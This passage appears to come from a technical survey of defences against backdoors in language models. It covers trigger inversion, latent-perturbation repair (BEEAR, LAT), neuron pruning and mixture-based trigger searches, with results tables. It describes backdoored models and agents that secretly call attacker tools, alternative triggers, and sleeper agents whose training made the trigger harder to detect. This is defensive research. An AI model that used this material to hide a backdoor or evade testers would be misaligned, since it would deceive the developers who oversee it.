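BAIT also won both of TrojAI's rounds on large language models, with a perfect AUC of 1.00. A team from SRI International matched that score in the April 2024 round by looking for sequences the model seemed to have memorized. Reese and colleagues list both results under trigger inversion, which they call arguably the program's most successful approach. But neither result came from optimizing a trigger, so the results don't show that trigger inversion works on models that write free text. Reese and colleagues also call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest models.

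An attacker who knows how BAIT works can try to break the link between the output's tokens by scattering some of them through harmless training answers. Shen and colleagues had to poison 20% of the training data and alter another 20% in this way before the score fell to 0.89, below the threshold. By then the model's answers to ordinary prompts were about a third worse.

BAIT's more serious limit is that it mainly targets backdoors with a fixed output. A model backdoored to comply with any harmful request, or to write insecure code for whatever function the user wants, has no single output for BAIT to find. Even when BAIT succeeds, it gives the defender the output and not the trigger, although the defender could then search for a trigger that produces that output.

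## Whether a latent perturbation matches any real input

The main objection to latent search is that it edits the model's activations directly, so it can succeed by putting the model into a state that no text would produce. Defenders reply that a perturbation doesn't have to match a real input to help remove a backdoor.

### Reachable and unreachable perturbations

A perturbation $\delta$ is reachable for a prompt $x$ if inserting some string $z$ would move the activations to about the same place:

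$$\min_{z}\;\big\|h_l(x \oplus z) - (h_l(x) + \delta)\big\| \le r.$$

The comparison covers only the token positions that $\delta$ changes. The largest acceptable mismatch is $r$, so $r = 0$ requires an exact match. For a universal perturbation, the same string has to work for every prompt.

Only a tiny fraction of perturbations exactly match a real input, because there are far more possible perturbations than token strings. Even at a length of 4,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows only about $10^{18{,}000}$ strings. BEEAR's perturbation consists of 20,480 numbers, which allows about $10^{98{,}600}$ perturbations at 16 bits per number. Nothing in the search favors the ones that match a real input.

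Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a related result about steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations at every token position. For two prompts $x$ and $x'$, they considered the mismatch

$$g(\theta) = \big\|h_\theta(x') - \tilde{h}_\theta(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $\tilde{h}_\theta(x)$ is the steered activation for $x$, and $h_\theta(x')$ is the ordinary activation for $x'$. The proof goes roughly as follows:

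1. If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, $g$ is a real-analytic function of the weights $\theta$, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
3. For some weights the two activations differ, so $g$ is not zero everywhere.
4. Randomly initialized weights therefore have zero probability of giving an exact match. An earlier proof by other researchers implies that a finite amount of ordinary training doesn't change this.

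The result covers both random vectors and difference-of-means vectors, which researchers make by subtracting the average activation for one group of prompts from the average for another. Someone could choose a vector to force a match at one token position, but the activations would then almost surely diverge at the next. The result doesn't quite cover BEEAR's perturbation, which uses a different vector at each of its five positions, but an optimizer whose objective doesn't reward matching a string is very unlikely to match one by accident.

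This is less damaging to latent search than it sounds, because an exact match is too strict a test. Even if a defender knew the planted trigger and calculated its average effect on the activations, adding that difference-of-means vector to a prompt's activations would almost surely not match any real input. The trigger shifts each prompt slightly differently, so the average is slightly off for all of them. A more useful test is whether some string comes close enough to have the same effect, but Mishra and colleagues leave closeness for future work.

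Their proof is also about activations, not outputs. Many different activations can lead to the same answer, so the proof doesn't establish their conclusion that no real prompt produces the steered behavior. In their tests, a simple change to the text got most chat models to comply with harmful requests nearly as often as steering did.

### The rounding problem

If a search has optimized a vector $e$ in place of a token's embedding, the obvious way to get text from it is to round it to the nearest row of the embedding matrix:

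$$t^* = \arg\min_{t}\;\|e - W_t\|.$$

Rounding a latent perturbation to real tokens works only if the model tolerates the error this introduces. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimized a single embedding that kept a model reasoning without ever finishing its answer. The embedding worked on all 50 problems in a first test, but after rounding, the loss typically returned to its level before optimization.

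Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the embedding more tolerant by adding random noise to it during the search. The search still succeeded with noise about ten times as large as the typical spread of values in the model's embedding matrix, but rounding ruined the result again. The optimizer may have offset the noise by making the vector longer, which would also have moved it farther from every real token. Rounding at regular intervals during the search didn't help either. The loss recovered after each rounding, then jumped just as much at the next.

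Rounding can also produce text that has nothing to do with what the vectors do. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, looked for soft prompts that would make GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, perform a classification task while rounding to an unrelated text $q$. They minimized

$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\|p - E(q)\|^2}{L},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the loss on the task with soft prompt $p$, $E(q)$ contains the embeddings of the unrelated text, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search pulls $p$ towards it. They used 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. The table gives the averages. The last column measures how many words the rounded prompt shares with the unrelated text.

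| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy near unrelated text | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Movie reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer to a question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

A soft prompt can classify movie reviews almost as well as the best one found even when replacing each of its vectors with the nearest token gives, for example, the instructions for a different task. Khashabi and colleagues call this prompt waywardness. They found it was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. Prompts of only four tokens were hard to move close to a chosen text without losing accuracy.

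The search was designed to find these texts, so the results show that wayward prompts exist, not that every search will find one. But their existence means a defender can't conclude that a perturbation is realistic just because it is close to the embeddings of some real text. That text may have a completely different effect, and the defender has to run the model on it to find out.

Mishra and colleagues got similar results from activations in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations every time, but with steered activations it always failed at the first token. When the researchers instead kept the closest token at each position, they in effect removed the perturbation: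 they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as usual.

That algorithm assumes the matching prompt is as long as the original. Mishra and colleagues therefore also tried putting up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often complied, as it did under steering. But adding examples moved its activations farther from the steered ones, so the text and the steering vector seem to have produced compliance in different ways.

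One way to address the rounding problem is to keep the search vectors tied to the vocabulary throughout. BEEAR and LAT avoid the problem because they never convert their perturbations into text.

### Clean models as a control

A strong enough perturbation can make a clean model misbehave too. Mishra and colleagues steered six ordinary chat models with a vector that suppresses refusals. Judged by whether their answers contained stock refusal phrases, the models complied with 98% to 100% of 572 harmful requests. A detector that flagged every model with a successful shared perturbation would have flagged all six.

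Li and colleagues found with their sentiment classifiers that a search over real strings still needs a control. A search based on the margin alone, where lower is stronger, could even identify the wrong target. In a model with a backdoor for "positive", the best single token for "negative" was "bland", with a margin of 0.064, while the best for "positive" was "Effective", at 0.241. However, a latent search has an additional source of false alarms, since it can also use states that no string produces.

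A proper control would run the same search on clean models of the same kind, with the same layer, prompts, size limit and number of steps. The defender could then check whether the suspect model needs an unusually small perturbation, much as Neural Cleanse looked for an unusually small patch. If no clean model is available, the defender could plant a known trigger in some copies of the suspect model, as Li and colleagues did to choose their settings, and compare those copies with the rest.

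All eight models in the main tests by Zeng and colleagues had backdoors. The tests show that BEEAR can remove a backdoor, but they don't show that finding a perturbation is a sign of a backdoor.

### The containment argument

The case for using unreachable perturbations in removal rests on where the planted trigger $t$ moves the activations. Write $s_x = h_l(x \oplus t) - h_l(x)$ for the shift it causes in prompt $x$. The argument is:

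1. When the trigger is present, the layers after layer $l$ receive $h_l(x) + s_x$.
2. Training makes the model give a safe answer for every activation in some region around $h_l(x)$.
3. If the region contains $h_l(x) + s_x$, the model gives a safe answer when the trigger is present.
4. The perturbations used in training therefore don't have to match any string, as long as the region that they make safe contains the trigger's shift.

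For a search with a size limit $\epsilon$, the argument has a precise form. If training succeeds in making

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(h_l(x) + \delta\big) \le c,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the safe answer, then the loss with the trigger is also at most $c$ whenever $\|s_x\| \le \epsilon$.

Step 2 is hard to achieve. Gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation, so a low loss on the one it finds doesn't guarantee a low loss everywhere in the region. Training also changes the weights below layer $l$, which can change $s_x$. Finally, a trigger adds tokens to the prompt. Later layers can still read the activations at those extra positions, but perturbing the original prompt's positions doesn't reproduce them.

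Containment often seems to hold well enough in practice. BEEAR and LAT greatly weakened backdoors without using the triggers, which would be hard to explain if the regions they made safe were unrelated to the triggers' shifts. In jailbreak experiments by Mishra and colleagues, a text attack succeeded on 92.8% of requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct but on none to a version trained with LAT. Steering still worked on 91% of requests to the LAT version. Training had evidently protected the states that this text attack could reach but left the model vulnerable in many others.

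*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this argument. It studies a simplified transformer that solves regression problems and derives an upper limit on the model's error when an attacker alters the input. This limit falls as the perturbations allowed in training get larger. One reason is that the model's embedding matrix can stretch a change to the input by at most its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, so a region of radius $\epsilon$ around the embeddings contains the effects of all input changes of length up to $\epsilon / \sigma_{\max}$. But the inputs in this model are continuous, so the theory leaves out the gaps between tokens that make real language models hard to analyze.

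### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and a harmful request has the activation (0, 0), where the model refuses. The model complies if the first number exceeds 2. The planted trigger shifts the activation to (3, 1), so the model complies.

The defender doesn't know this and searches for perturbations of length up to 4. The best one is (4, 0), since only the first number matters. Suppose no string produces it. Training the model to refuse at (4, 0) raises the threshold from 2 to, say, 4.5. The first number of the triggered activation is only 3, so the model now refuses there too. Containment holds even though the defender trained on an unreachable perturbation.

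Now suppose the defender allows perturbations only up to length 2.5. The search finds (2.5, 0), which also makes the model comply, and training raises the threshold to 2.8. The defender can't find another perturbation that works, so the repair looks successful. But the trigger still moves the first number to 3, so the model still complies. The trigger's shift has a length of $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.2$, which puts it outside the region the defender searched.

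Containment can also fail inside the size limit. Suppose the model complies if the first number exceeds 2 or the second exceeds 3, and the trigger shifts the activation to (0.5, 3.5). This shift has a length of about 3.5, which is within a limit of 4. The search again finds (4, 0), because (4, 0) exceeds the first threshold by 2, while (0, 4) exceeds the second by only 1. Training raises the first threshold to 4.5 and leaves the second at 3, so the trigger still works. A second search on the changed model would find (0, 4), and training on that would stop the trigger. This is a good reason to repeat the search after every change to the weights, as BEEAR does, but 20,480 numbers allow far more routes to bad behavior than the two in this example.

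### The size and position of the region

The size limit has to be large enough to include the trigger's shift, but a larger limit admits more perturbations that no real input can produce, and training on those can damage the model's ordinary behavior. In the embedding layer, a very small limit excludes every real change to the text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the distances between the 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, by the largest difference in any one coordinate. The two closest tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 0.106. The paper studies perturbations of at most 0.001 or 0.002, so none of them could turn one token into another. Training within such a limit might still help by making the model smoother, but the containment argument wouldn't explain that benefit.

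Defenders mostly choose the limit on perturbation size by trial and error, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for LAT. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT for comparison, applies a limit of 6.0 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Activation vectors usually get longer in later layers, so the same limit probably allows a smaller relative change there.

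Measurements of real inputs would be a better basis for the choice. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) plots how far apart paraphrases of the same question are in embedding space, including the paraphrase on which the model does worst. A defender could use distances like these as a minimum, or plant a trigger and measure the shift it causes.

A known trigger's shift is only a rough guide to an unknown trigger's. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.8 between the shifts of different types of triggers. If two shifts have the same length and a similarity of 0.8, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.63$ times that length.

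BEEAR has no explicit size limit, so in practice the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the perturbation goes.

The center of the region matters as well as its size. *MixAT* (2025) tested this on jailbreaks of Zephyr-7B, a chat model. One method trained on perturbations around the embeddings of plain harmful requests. MixAT also used perturbations around paraphrases designed to persuade the model to comply. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks worked:

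| Training inputs | At least one attack worked |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% |
| Perturbed requests (two versions) | 67.5% and 70% |
| Paraphrased attacks, not perturbed | 77.5% |
| Perturbed requests and unperturbed paraphrases | 22.5% |
| Perturbed requests and perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 15% |

Regions around plain requests evidently missed many real attacks. Most of the improvement came from including both kinds of training input, and perturbing the paraphrases added a little more. The equivalent for a backdoor would be to center the region on prompts containing a working trigger, but the defender doesn't have such a trigger at the start.

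Sharing one perturbation across prompts, as BEEAR does, makes it more like a trigger but doesn't ensure that any real prompt can produce the same activations. The vectors that Mishra and colleagues used to suppress refusals worked on nearly all 572 requests, yet according to their proof, adding these vectors almost surely produces activations that no prompt does. A shared perturbation also tests only one route to the bad behavior at a time, so the search can miss the backdoor's route, as in the last version of the two-number example.

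The choice of layer affects whether one region can contain the activation shifts that many triggers cause. In the early layers, where those shifts have less in common, the region would have to be large or happen to extend in the right direction. BEEAR's perturbation also covers only the last five positions, so the trigger's influence must have reached those positions by the perturbed layer. Because LAT perturbs four layers at once, it depends less on the choice of any one layer.

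None of these choices guarantees containment, and the defender can't check it directly without the attacker's trigger. As a partial test, the defender could plant a second trigger before the repair, keep it out of the repair's training data, and see whether it still works afterwards. If it still worked, the region would be too small or in the wrong place. Even if it stopped working, the attacker's trigger might still work, especially if that trigger had a different purpose.

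## Removing too much or too little

When a defender trains a model against a perturbation, the training may cover too much or too little. It may cover activations that harmless requests also produce, and the model may then refuse those requests or get worse at ordinary tasks. Or it may cover only the inputs the defender found, so that other inputs still set off the backdoor.

### How a repair spreads to harmless requests

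BEEAR trains a model to refuse while a perturbation pushes it to answer "Sure". But a helpful model might also begin its answer to a harmless request with "Sure". If the perturbation represents compliance in general, the model can lower its training loss by refusing whenever it would otherwise comply.

The activations of triggered and harmless requests may be close enough to make this likely. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. At layer 1, the activations for the two kinds of harmful request were similar. By layers 11 and 21, those for triggered requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and at layer 31 they were more like those for harmless requests than those for harmful requests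 without the trigger. The trigger seems to make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

A defender who trains the model to refuse at the triggered activations therefore trains it to refuse near the activations of harmless requests. BEEAR's best layers, 9 to 12, are roughly where the shift becomes visible. The samples were small (100 harmless requests and 50 triggered ones), and the comparison doesn't show that the two groups overlap. But it explains why a repair needs something that preserves the model's ordinary behavior.

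### BEEAR without anchoring data

BEEAR uses performance-anchoring examples to keep the model helpful while it removes the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues tested their effect on the Llama model with the 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt. The model's helpfulness collapsed when they used no anchoring examples, but when they included some, the ratio of anchoring examples to harmful requests made little difference.

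Zeng and colleagues also varied the total number of anchoring examples, giving the defender 0, 50, 100 or 150 along with 150 harmful requests. Fifty examples were enough to keep the model helpful. They describe 50 as about the minimum, but they tried nothing between 0 and 50, so fewer might be enough.

This result is encouraging for defenders because fifty examples are easy to collect, but it comes from one model and one measure of helpfulness. That measure, MT-Bench, uses GPT-4 to grade a model's answers. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench mostly assesses style and may miss losses in reasoning or other skills. In their main tests, they also used it to decide when to stop training, so the reported scores are not an independent check on the damage. For the coding model, they measured whether the code was safe but not whether it worked.

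### The side effects of LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues tested directly for over-refusal in their jailbreak experiments. They had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, then measured how often Llama-2-7B-chat answered them. The ranges are standard errors over three training runs.

| Training | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 97.6% |
| Refusal training | 93.6% ± 3.5 |
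| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 93.8% ± 2.1 |
| Refusal training with perturbed embeddings | 94.4% ± 2.8 |
| The same with LAT added | 96.2% ± 1.6 |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) did the least harm, lowering compliance by 1.4 percentage points, but the margins of error are too large to be sure of the ranking. Ordinary refusal training did at least as much harm without any perturbation. Much of the over-refusal may therefore come from training on refusals, whichever search the defender uses. R2D2 also lowered the model's score on a single-turn version of MT-Bench from 0.633 to 0.569, so token search has side effects too.

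By contrast, Llama-3-8B-instruct with LAT scored 61.3% on MMLU, down from 63.8%. Refusal training alone left the score at 63.9%, so the perturbations probably did cause the loss. A test for over-refusal would not have detected it, because the model with LAT still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests, down from 100%.

These figures all come from protecting models against jailbreaks. The loss on MMLU was smaller in the backdoor experiments.

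### A later test of BEEAR

Iwahana and colleagues ran BEEAR on three backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the attack success rate (ASR) and helpfulness on MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10. The last column gives the score after their own method, which adds a "BadMagic" backdoor and then removes it.

| Planted trigger | ASR before | ASR after BEEAR | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after BEEAR | MT-Bench after "BadMagic" |
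|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 8% | 5.30 | 1.59 | 5.44 |
| Shakespeare style | 93% | 59% | 5.21 | 4.74 | 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 16% | 5.04 | 4.56 | 5.19 |

BEEAR removed too much in the first model and too little in the second. The third model had both problems to a lesser degree. These results are far from those of Zeng and colleagues, who got every ASR below 10% while helpfulness rose slightly.

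The first model may have learned to refuse almost everything. Iwahana and colleagues count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that wrote gibberish would have had a high ASR. This model's ASR was 8%, so it was still producing refusals. If it also refused ordinary questions, it would score very badly on MT-Bench. Only its answers to harmless requests could confirm that it refused those too.

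The test may be unfair to BEEAR. Iwahana and colleagues ran each case once and mostly used default settings. They perturbed layer 10 of a newer model than any in the original tests. A defender who watched MT-Bench during training, as Zeng and colleagues recommend, would have noticed the collapse and could have tried other settings. However, the same settings ruined one model and did much less damage to the other two, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't predict which will happen.

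The "BadMagic" method also has side effects. It slightly improved the three Llama models, but it lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points when Iwahana and colleagues applied it to backdoored copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct.

### One setting, both mistakes

DeCNIP, the repair method that Li, Han and colleagues propose, trades one mistake against the other through a factor $\alpha$. It finds the neurons whose activity changes most when a trigger is present and multiplies their weights by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ the model is unchanged, and the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still works more than 80% of the time. With $\alpha$ near 0, backdoors work least often, but the models do much worse on tests of coding, conversation and following instructions.

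The best compromise was around $\alpha = 0.1$, although the paper's list of settings gives 0.01. The method changes only about 0.1% of the neurons on average, but a repair that small can still do serious damage, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to safety.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Steering a model's activations can damage its written answers in ways that multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU miss. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), where they used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

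A long answer gives a damaged model many more chances to fail than a short one. Suppose a change to the model gives each new token a 1% chance of sending the answer off course. A multiple-choice answer that needs one token would stay on course 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer would do so only about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200}$). Real figures would differ because errors are not independent and models sometimes recover from them.

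Harabor and colleagues tested steering, not training, so their result doesn't prove that LAT did hidden damage, but it does mean that a small loss on MMLU is weak evidence that a repaired model still writes well. Sheshadri and colleagues also used MT-Bench in their jailbreak tests, and the small drop in Llama-3's score, from 0.839 to 0.829, is more reassuring.

The steering results were mostly negative. Harabor and colleagues built one direction from the six questions that Anthropic had used for its probes of the coding model, and it worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking at least one of them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. Evidently, a defender cannot always turn off a backdoor with a direction that reveals it.

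### Three ways to limit the damage

**Anchoring data** trains the model to keep giving good answers to harmless prompts. BEEAR uses it in every weight update. In their jailbreak experiments on Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated latent adversarial training (LAT) with ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations.

**A KL penalty** compares the repaired model with the original. One way to write it is

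$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{repair}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x_j)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_j)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the original weights, the $x_j$ are harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model answers a harmless request with probability 0.95 and refuses it with probability 0.05. If the repair changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, the penalty is about 0.001. If it changes them to 0.60 and 0.40, the penalty is about 0.33, more than 300 times as large. The penalty therefore tolerates small changes but strongly discourages the model from starting to refuse.

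Sheshadri and colleagues used a KL penalty for Llama-3 and found that it generally preserved performance better than alternating with fine-tuning. The penalty has two drawbacks for backdoor removal. It would preserve any damage from installing the backdoor, whereas good anchoring examples might repair it. It would also pull the model back towards its backdoored answer if one of the harmless prompts contained the trigger, which could easily happen with a trigger like "Current year: 2024".

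**A norm bound** keeps training closer to activations that the model produces. But if a trigger moves harmful requests close to harmless ones, a bound loose enough to include the trigger's shift will also include points near harmless requests. A bound therefore can't replace anchoring data or a KL penalty. BEEAR has no explicit bound, which may partly explain why it did so badly without anchoring data.

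All three methods protect only what the defender thinks to include. For example, chatbot conversations may not preserve a model's ability to write code. A sensible set of tests would include harmless requests that sound harmful, long answers, and runnable programs. Li, Han and colleagues used HumanEval, which checks whether a model's code works, along with MT-Bench and 2,000 everyday instructions.

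Researchers who know the trigger should also add it to harmless requests. A repaired model that refuses to write any code when the prompt mentions 2024 has lost a useful ability, but it would pass every test that doesn't mention the year.

### Training on the wrong prompts

The sleeper-agent experiments are the best-known case of removing too little. Hubinger and colleagues searched for prompts that made a backdoored model misbehave without its trigger, then trained the model to behave well on those prompts. The model stopped misbehaving on them, but the planted trigger still worked.

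The training also made the backdoor harder to notice. Beforehand, the model sometimes misbehaved on prompts that only resembled its trigger, which gave testers a chance to discover the problem. The training penalized those responses, so the model learned to distinguish its real trigger more precisely. For example, if 1% of a tester's prompts set off the backdoor by accident, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts will almost certainly find it. If training cuts that share to 1 in 100,000, the same tester has only about a 1% chance of finding it.

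The repair therefore improved the result of the test that a defender would use to check the repair. Testing again with new prompts from the same source wouldn't help much, because the model has learned to behave well on that kind of prompt.

Similarly, if a defender can't measure the ASR, a repair that leaves most of the backdoor in place can look better than one that removes it. When Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with GCG, the models they trained on GCG suffixes in the wrong position kept most of their backdoor but scored 5.37 and 5.47 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.95 after BEEAR.

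### Alternative triggers

Even training on the planted trigger may not remove the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers after defenses had reduced the known trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing. They could still produce the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time by using "alternative triggers", which are different changes to the image.

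Their method first finds the backdoor's direction $d$, which is the average activation for triggered images minus the average for clean ones, scaled to length 1. It then alters an image $x$ to increase

$$J(x) = -\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y_t\big) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle.$$

The first term, a cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, rises as the classifier $f$ becomes more confident in the attacker's label $y_t$. The second, weighted by $\beta$, rises as the activation $\varphi(x)$ moves along the backdoor's direction. Limiting how much each pixel can change keeps the altered image close to the original. The direction can be recalculated after each defense.

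The experiments covered four kinds of attack, three defenses and two networks (ResNet-18 and VGG-19). Neither network is a language model. Language models are harder to attack because the attacker has to choose whole tokens.

It is also unclear how much of the 90% is due to the backdoor. Small, carefully chosen changes can fool clean image classifiers too, and Abad and colleagues found that a standard attack without the second term succeeded about as often. They argue that both attacks use the backdoor, since both move the activations along $d$. But they also found that moving along $d$ strongly increases the score for the attacker's label, so nearly any attack that produces that label might move the activations that way. The clearest test is to run the same attack, with the same pixel limit, on a clean classifier.

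Language models have working triggers other than the planted one and some of its fragments. DeCNIP uses a search much like GCG to find three-token strings. Most of the strings it found were gibberish with no resemblance to the planted triggers, yet they worked about as well. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, they had an average ASR of 80.3%, compared with 82.4% for the planted triggers. The rates are close partly because Li, Han and colleagues kept only strings that reached at least 90% of the planted trigger's ASR. Some of the strings could also be ordinary jailbreaks that would work on a clean model.

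Li, Han and colleagues repaired the models by weakening neurons that they chose using the found strings. Averaged over five models, the ASR of the planted triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, and that of the found strings fell to 2.9%. A repair based on the wrong string can therefore remove the planted backdoor, at least when it changes the neurons that the string affects instead of training the model to ignore the string. The repair was less successful on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the planted triggers still worked about 10% of the time.

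### Backdoors that return

A low ASR after a repair may not last through further training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) studied agents based on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 that had been fine-tuned on poisoned data to call an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, they called it at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which nobody had tampered with, then raised the rate to 40–98% on the kinds of input used in training and 13–30% on new ones.

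The attacker can make the tool return correct answers, so an agent that calls it earns more reward than one that works alone, and training strengthens the habit of calling it. This may explain the contrast with the credential-stealing agents of Zhan and colleagues, whose backdoors barely changed during reinforcement learning. Uploading a file to an attacker presumably doesn't help an agent complete its task.

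Zhang was not testing a repair, but an ASR of 0.2% would count as a success in every removal experiment described so far, and a defender could easily mistake such a model for a clean one. A developer who plans to train a repaired model further should therefore test it again after that training.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Removing a backdoor is a different task, but a backdoor that was hidden and not removed would be hard to detect from the attack success rate, which measures only the model's behavior on the test prompts.

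### Which models to repair

Zeng and colleagues propose running BEEAR on every model, while CSO-LLM's developers prefer to repair only models in which a defender has detected a backdoor. They disagree mainly about the risk of side effects. Zeng and colleagues argue that BEEAR preserves a model's abilities, so a developer loses little by treating a model that turns out to be clean.

How many repairs detection avoids depends on how common backdoors are. The token version of CSO-LLM missed about 7% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged about 6% of clean ones. At those rates, a defender with 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, who repaired only the flagged models would repair about 71 and miss fewer than one backdoored model on average. Repairing all 1,000 would treat any missed model too, but would add about 1,400 unnecessary repairs for each additional backdoored model treated. If 200 of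 the 1,000 models had backdoors, that figure would be about 56.

This favors detection for models from a trusted source and general treatment for models from a suspicious one. But CSO-LLM's detection rates apply to models that choose from a fixed set of answers, and detection is much less dependable for models that write free text. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests a range of techniques and finds that some can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. A flag alone is of limited use for repairing a model, because BEEAR and LAT both need an example of the unwanted behavior.

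The case for treating every model is also incomplete, because the main tests of BEEAR included no clean models. The improvement in MT-Bench scores is therefore weak evidence of how BEEAR would affect one. The most useful missing experiment would be to run BEEAR on several clean models and measure how often they refuse harmless requests, how well they write and whether their code still works.

Treating every model would also require choosing which backdoors to target, because a repair aimed at jailbreaks may do nothing about a backdoor with another purpose. Iwahana and colleagues suggest adding and removing several backdoors with different purposes, but they warn that this would take more computation and might make the model less useful.

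BEEAR is also unsuitable for some models. According to Harabor and colleagues, more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. Individuals upload most of them, so they are an obvious place to hide a backdoor. But BEEAR normally uses the model's own refusals as its safe answers, and these models hardly refuse anything. A defender could supply refusals from another model, but training on them would undo the change that made people download the model.

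## Continuous searches that stay tied to the vocabulary

A search over free vectors can end up far from every real token. Relaxation reduces this problem by allowing only weighted mixtures of token embeddings. For each position in the trigger, the defender keeps a weight $p_j$ for every vocabulary item $j$. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. The model receives the mixture

$$e(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j W_j,$$

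where $W_j$ is the embedding of token $j$. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, this is an ordinary token. Unlike tokens, the weights can change a little at a time, so gradient descent works on them.

The slope of the loss with respect to $p_j$ is $W_j \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient at the mixture. GCG uses the same kind of score only to shortlist tokens to test. Relaxation uses the scores to shift weight directly towards the tokens that look best. The aim is for one token to end up with all the weight.

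### A mixture that works when no token does

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: "cat" with the embedding (2, 0), "sun" with (0, 2) and "tea" with (0, 0). The trigger is one token long, and the loss at an embedding $(a, b)$ is $(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$.

| Weights on cat, sun, tea | Embedding | Loss | Probability of the unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 14% |
| 0, 1, 0 | (0, 2) | 2 | 14% |
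| 0, 0, 1 | (0, 0) | 2 | 14% |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.22 | 80% |
| ½, ½, 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 100% |

Starting from equal weights, the scores are −1.33 for "cat", −1.33 for "sun" and 0 for "tea". Gradient descent therefore takes weight away from "tea" and shares it between the other two until each has half. The model is then certain to give the unwanted answer, although no real token produces that answer more than 14% of the time. Moving towards a single token raises the loss, for example to 1.28 with 90% "cat" and 10% "sun".

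Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, found the same problem in real models. When they searched over mixtures without favoring single tokens, the loss became extremely small in clean models as well as backdoored ones. Their explanation is that a model trains only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its behavior between those embeddings is largely undefined.

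The weights are also ambiguous. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, infinitely many sets of weights can usually produce the same mixture. The model receives only the mixture, so the loss is the same for all of these sets.

### Getting from a mixture to a token

**GBDA** (gradient-based distributional attack) adds random noise to the weights. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues gave every token an adjustable score $\theta_j$ and drew the weights afresh at each step:

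$$p_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + u_j)/T\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\theta_v + u_v)/T\big)}.$$

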